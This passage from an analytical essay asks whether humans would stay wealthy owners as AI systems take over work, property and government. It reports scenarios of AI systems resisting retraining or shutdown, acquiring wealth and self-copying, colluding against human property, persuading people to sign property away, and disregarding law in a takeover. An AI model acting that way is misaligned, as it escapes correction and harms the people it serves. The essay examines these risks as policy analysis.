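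Millidge also expects value to leak to AI agents through ordinary trade. A landlord knew roughly what a field would produce, so he could charge a farmer nearly everything above the family's keep. He had much less idea what a cotton mill on the same field would earn. If a farmer could pay £50 a year and a mill made £1,000, competing landlords might let the site for £60, and the mill owner would keep the other £940. People who owned chips and rented them to AI agents would be in the landlord's position. They would charge the market price, and an agent that found an unusually valuable use for the chips would keep the difference. (Human shareholders might also have little control over the companies that such agents ran.)

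### A leak of 1 per cent

A small transfer of ownership can matter a great deal if it continues for long enough. Suppose people own everything at first, and 1 per cent of their remaining share passes to AI systems in each round, which could be a year or a generation. After n rounds, humanity's share is 0.99^n, which is about 90 per cent after 10 rounds, 50 per cent after 69 and 10 per cent after 229.

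People could still get richer as their share fell. After 69 rounds humanity would own half of everything, but if total wealth grew by 5 per cent a round, the total would be 29 times as large and people would have more than 14 times what they started with. Their wealth would shrink only if growth fell below about 1 per cent a round.

The calculation assumes that no wealth ever returns to people. If a tax returned 3 per cent of the AI systems' wealth to people each round, humanity's share would fall towards 75 per cent and then stay there. The calculation also assumes that AI systems take 1 per cent of everything people own, whereas the mill owners mostly kept part of the new wealth rather than taking the landlords' fields. The table shows how many years humanity's share would take to fall to half if AI systems captured only part of the yearly growth in people's wealth and kept all the growth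 in their own.

| Part of people's gains that AI systems capture | Economy grows 5% a year | Economy grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,455 years | 416 years |
| 10% | 145 years | 41 years |
| 50% | 29 years | 8 years |

A leak of 1 per cent of the gains would hardly matter for centuries. Millidge guesses that established owners got less than half of the value created in the Industrial Revolution, and that the same is true today. If that pattern held for humanity, it would be in the bottom row of the table. But he gives no data for this, and at present the rest goes largely to human workers and founders. The table supports his claim that faster growth dilutes old owners sooner. In the bottom right-hand cell, people own only half of the economy after eight years, though they are about twice as rich as before.

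### Rich families and faithful stewards

Many aristocratic families stayed rich. The Grosvenor family, headed by the Duke of Westminster, still owns large parts of Mayfair and Belgravia, two of the most expensive districts in London. Owners of land near a growing city or above a coal seam did much better than those with only wheat fields, whose rents fell when cheap American grain reached Europe in the 1870s.

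Surviving fortunes are easier to notice than lost ones, though. Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles in the eighteenth century, around 2 per cent of its population, and many of their descendants have no estate. Russian nobles lost theirs in 1917. Millidge thinks most people would probably live much better than now during a transition lasting decades or centuries, while their relative power declined. The families that are still rich are evidence against a prediction that people would end up poor, which he doesn't make.

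A more serious problem with the analogy is that mill owners worked for themselves. If every aristocrat had employed a brilliant steward who found the best mills, ran them and handed over all the profits, the aristocracy might own most of Britain's industry today. AI systems that faithfully served their owners would be like these stewards. They could spot new forms of capital as quickly as any independent AI, and advise owners who had no idea what that capital could earn.

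Millidge accepts much of this. He sees little commercial reason to build AI agents that work for themselves, and he proposes preventing AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs. He still expects some to appear through mistakes, malice or a gradual increase in autonomy. Barnett adds in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* that an AI system trained to serve one billionaire might keep operating on its own after he died, doing what it thought he would have wanted. Some people might also create independent AI systems on purpose, much as parents want children with lives of their own.

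Independent AI systems would need money before they could become rival owners. A commenter on Barnett's essay doubts that they could earn much, because AI workers are easy to copy. Competition between copies would push their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save, however clever they are. Aristocrats, by contrast, lost ground to people who could save from their earnings. Barnett replies that the first independent AI systems would enter a labour market where workers are still scarce, so they could earn more than their running costs for a while, and for longer if regulation limited their numbers.

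The commenter's argument is a good reason to expect wages to move wealth from humans to AI systems only slowly. It applies less well to an AI agent that runs a business, since copies of the agent might not have its customers or patents.

### Would AI systems respect human property?

All of this assumes that AI systems would obey property law. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligent AI for more than two decades, sees no reason why they should. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that one might as well write "I OWN YOU" on an index card and wave it at the sea.

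A 2024 essay by Yudkowsky disputes some optimists' hope that a superintelligence would leave people alone because they need so little. He imagines AI systems surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap so that sunlight could reach Earth would reduce the energy they collect by only about 0.000000045 per cent. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford that, but he doesn't give $77 to everybody who wants it. Arnault's family and company did, however, pledge €200 million towards rebuilding Notre-Dame, so a great deal depends on whether the AI cares about people even slightly.

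Fernando Borretti argues in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* that human owners could lose everything even if AI is obedient. In his scenario, a government at war wants a company's factories and the shareholders object. Governments that seized property in the past damaged their own economies, because the people who ran the businesses lost their reason to work hard. An AI manager would carry on as before under its new owner. Rival governments would then have to let AI systems make more and more of their decisions, since people are slow and need sleep, until officials became as unnecessary as shareholders.

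The seizure of the factories depends on whether governments keep honouring claims they no longer need to. Borretti's further step, from human to AI government, depends on competition so fierce that no country can risk waiting for a human decision. That is plausible for missile defence, which has to work in minutes, but much less so for pensions or land law. Still, a state that had handed its army to AI systems might struggle to keep control of anything else.

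A world with many AI systems might not be safer for human owners. *On Owning Galaxies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the systems could agree to respect one another's property but not ours, much as people make contracts with each other but not with dogs. They might even be able to take our property legally, because a vastly more intelligent negotiator could persuade people to sign it away.

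In the comments on the essay, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that property could survive. Developers already train their models to follow a written specification, and he expects future specifications to include instructions such as serving users well and not breaking national law. If that training worked on a superintelligence, today's laws and fortunes could carry over into the new economy, partly because nobody would have had time to replace them. The essay's author objects that such documents are written for chatbots, and that a model trained to follow one may not want to follow it once it has the power to do otherwise. Nobody has yet shown that the training would work on a superintelligence. If it did, developers could presumably also make AI systems obey laws that pay for people's food and housing, which would protect people without property too.

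Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that even a selfish superintelligence might not take everything. If several compete, people can move to the one that treats them best. If there is only one, it benefits from what people produce, as a dictator benefits from a productive country. If people own assets worth 300 and produce 100 a year, a ruler who takes 40 a year has more after eight years than one who seizes the 300 at the start and leaves people unable to work.

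This second argument is much weaker under full automation. If machines can make everything more cheaply than people can, a superintelligence has no reason to protect what people produce, and people have nothing it could want except the 300.

### Should AI systems own property?

The law currently treats an AI system as the property of the company that made it, as *AI Rights for Human Safety* explains (Salib and Goldstein, 2026). An AI system can't own a house or sue anyone, and no court will enforce a promise made to it. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

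The legal scholar Lawrence Solum rejected a comparison between AI systems and companies, which own property and sign contracts even though they aren't human. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against legal personhood for AI, discusses his view that a company's rights still seem to depend on the rights and property of the people behind it. An AI system that owned itself would have no such people.

Salib and Goldstein want the law to change for human safety, not for the AI's benefit. A company that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goals will want to retrain it or switch it off. A capable AI has reason to resist, which gives people reason to act first. In their model, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of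 3,000.

Rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damage would let humans and AI systems trade. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 exchanges each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. An AI with savings would also have something to lose, so a court could deter it with a fine.

This sum counts distant gains as fully as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein write that allowing for impatience would generally just require more exchanges. But impatience can also remove the reason for peace. If each exchange is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000. Peace then requires either very patient traders or exchanges so frequent that each is worth almost as much as the last.

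The larger difficulty for the owner-class argument is that people must have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights would not keep people safe once their labour was worthless and AI systems had bought whatever resources they wanted. They think human work could stay valuable for a long time if AI systems were short of something people don't need, such as chips. An AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its computing power for something better, but an AI short of energy, which people also need, would have little reason to keep them fed. Under full automation, a machine would be cheaper at every task, so people could no longer rely on the value of their work for protection.

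In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AI systems that relied on property law would have a reason not to rob people, even if nobody hired those people and they did nothing but collect rent. He compares this to the question of why the other 49 American states don't vote to take Alaska's property, which is worth about $1 trillion, even though they could change the law and would easily win a war. His main answer is that every other state would then worry about being next, and investment would collapse.

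Assadi works for Mechanize, the company behind *Life after work*, and answered objections in episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026). The host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that Alaskans are much like other Americans, while AI systems could easily tell themselves apart from people who produced nothing. Assadi replied that today's useful AI will one day be obsolete, so if the useless lose their property, an older AI system with savings has as much to fear from newer systems as people do. AI systems could possibly avoid this through constant upgrades, but Assadi said people might be upgraded too. Filan thought people would be harder to upgrade, because engineers can record how an AI was trained and look inside it much more easily than they can study a brain.

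The fear of being next gives AI systems a real reason for restraint, but only if there are many of them with different abilities and none can win alone. Assadi acknowledges that a single dominant AI would have nobody to fear, and he thinks there is a 5 to 10 per cent chance of a runaway improvement in software that could produce one. His most worrying precedent is Tasmania, where British settlers in the nineteenth century met people with far simpler technology and no shared legal system, and took everything. He expects AI systems that develop slowly within human institutions to behave more like Amazon, which doesn't rob smaller businesses such as ice-cream sellers.

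In the interview, Assadi accepts that under his proposal people could own land, chip factories and even the companies that make AI, but not the AI systems themselves. This might reduce their income only slightly. In the model by Growiec and colleagues described earlier, nearly all income ends up going to hardware and almost none to AI software, so people who still owned the chips would receive most of the money. They would lose it only as AI systems saved enough to buy chips of their own.

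Assadi thinks wages for AI would give developers a commercial reason to solve alignment, since only an AI that wanted to repay its training costs would be worth building. Mowshowitz is more worried about AI systems accumulating savings. He argues that they could hardly do business without property, but that once they had it they would come to own all the capital, because the best investors would be AI systems. They could also copy themselves. Starting from a single copy, a population that doubled every month would outnumber humanity within three years.

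Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems any right to reproduce, improve themselves or keep their activities private. They would also withdraw property rights from an AI that used its wealth to become more dangerous. They see no clear need to let AI systems vote, since foreign companies can own American property without voting in American elections. These limits would make an AI takeover through the market slower and easier to detect, if a government could enforce them against systems that might be smarter than its inspectors.

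The case for granting property rights is much stronger for AI systems that already act independently than for faithful ones. An AI that will pursue its own goals anyway may do so more peacefully if it has a lawful way to get what it wants. A faithful AI has no such goals, so giving it property would not make it more peaceful and would create a new way for wealth to leave human ownership.

### A labouring class of machines

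If AI systems did all the work, they might be a new working class, but they would not strictly be workers, because a worker sells her own labour, whereas an AI system's owner sells its labour and keeps the money. That makes the AI more like the slave in Aristotle's *Politics* than like a factory worker. An AI that owned itself and had to earn money to pay for its computing power would be a worker in the ordinary sense.

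If AI systems are merely tools, this is only a matter of words, because owning a tool does not wrong it, but it matters a great deal if some of them have experiences or wishes that count morally. Salib and Goldstein stress how hard it is to know whether AI systems will have welfare, or what would be good for them if they did. A system trained on human writing can describe suffering fluently whether or not it feels anything.

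If there were a trillion AI workers and about 8 billion people, humans would be less than 1 per cent of the combined population. If each AI worker counted as somebody, full automation would leave more than 99 per cent of that population working for the rest, a harsher version of Qatar's division between citizens and migrant workers. It isn't obvious how to count AI workers, since a thousand copies of one system might be a thousand individuals or something closer to one. But the owner-class argument replaces Qatar's migrants with machines so that nobody has to be in the migrants' position, which works only if the machines don't count as somebody.

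In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett asks readers to imagine parents who have a child genetically engineered to serve them, and who have her mind rewritten whenever she develops wishes of her own. Most people would be horrified, and he sees no good reason to judge similar treatment of an AI differently because its mind runs on chips. He thinks advanced AI systems will probably have complex preferences, and that these deserve weight even if the systems don't feel pleasure and pain as people do. This view fits awkwardly with *Life after work*, which he co-wrote and which promises people a life supported by a vast AI workforce.

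Barnett thinks it could be acceptable for humanity to lose most of its relative wealth and power, as the aristocracy did, provided this happened peacefully. He would grant AIs freedoms cautiously, because people have little experience of how they behave, and he would punish any that broke the law. But he rejects the idea that an AI's goals must serve people before it deserves any freedom.

His critics reply that this amounts to surrendering in advance. Anyone can make a takeover acceptable by deciding to care about whoever takes over, but the new rulers might not care about humans in return. His comparison with a child also ignores that developers have some choice about what kind of mind they create. They could try to build capable systems that have no wishes ownership would frustrate, which would avoid the choice between slavery and giving up control. Nobody knows how to do this reliably,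 or how to check that it has worked.

If people lost control peacefully, they could still live on what they owned. Barnett would not call the loss peaceful if AI systems stole humanity's wealth or made the planet too hot to live on, so his argument is no reassurance about the outcomes Yudkowsky fears.
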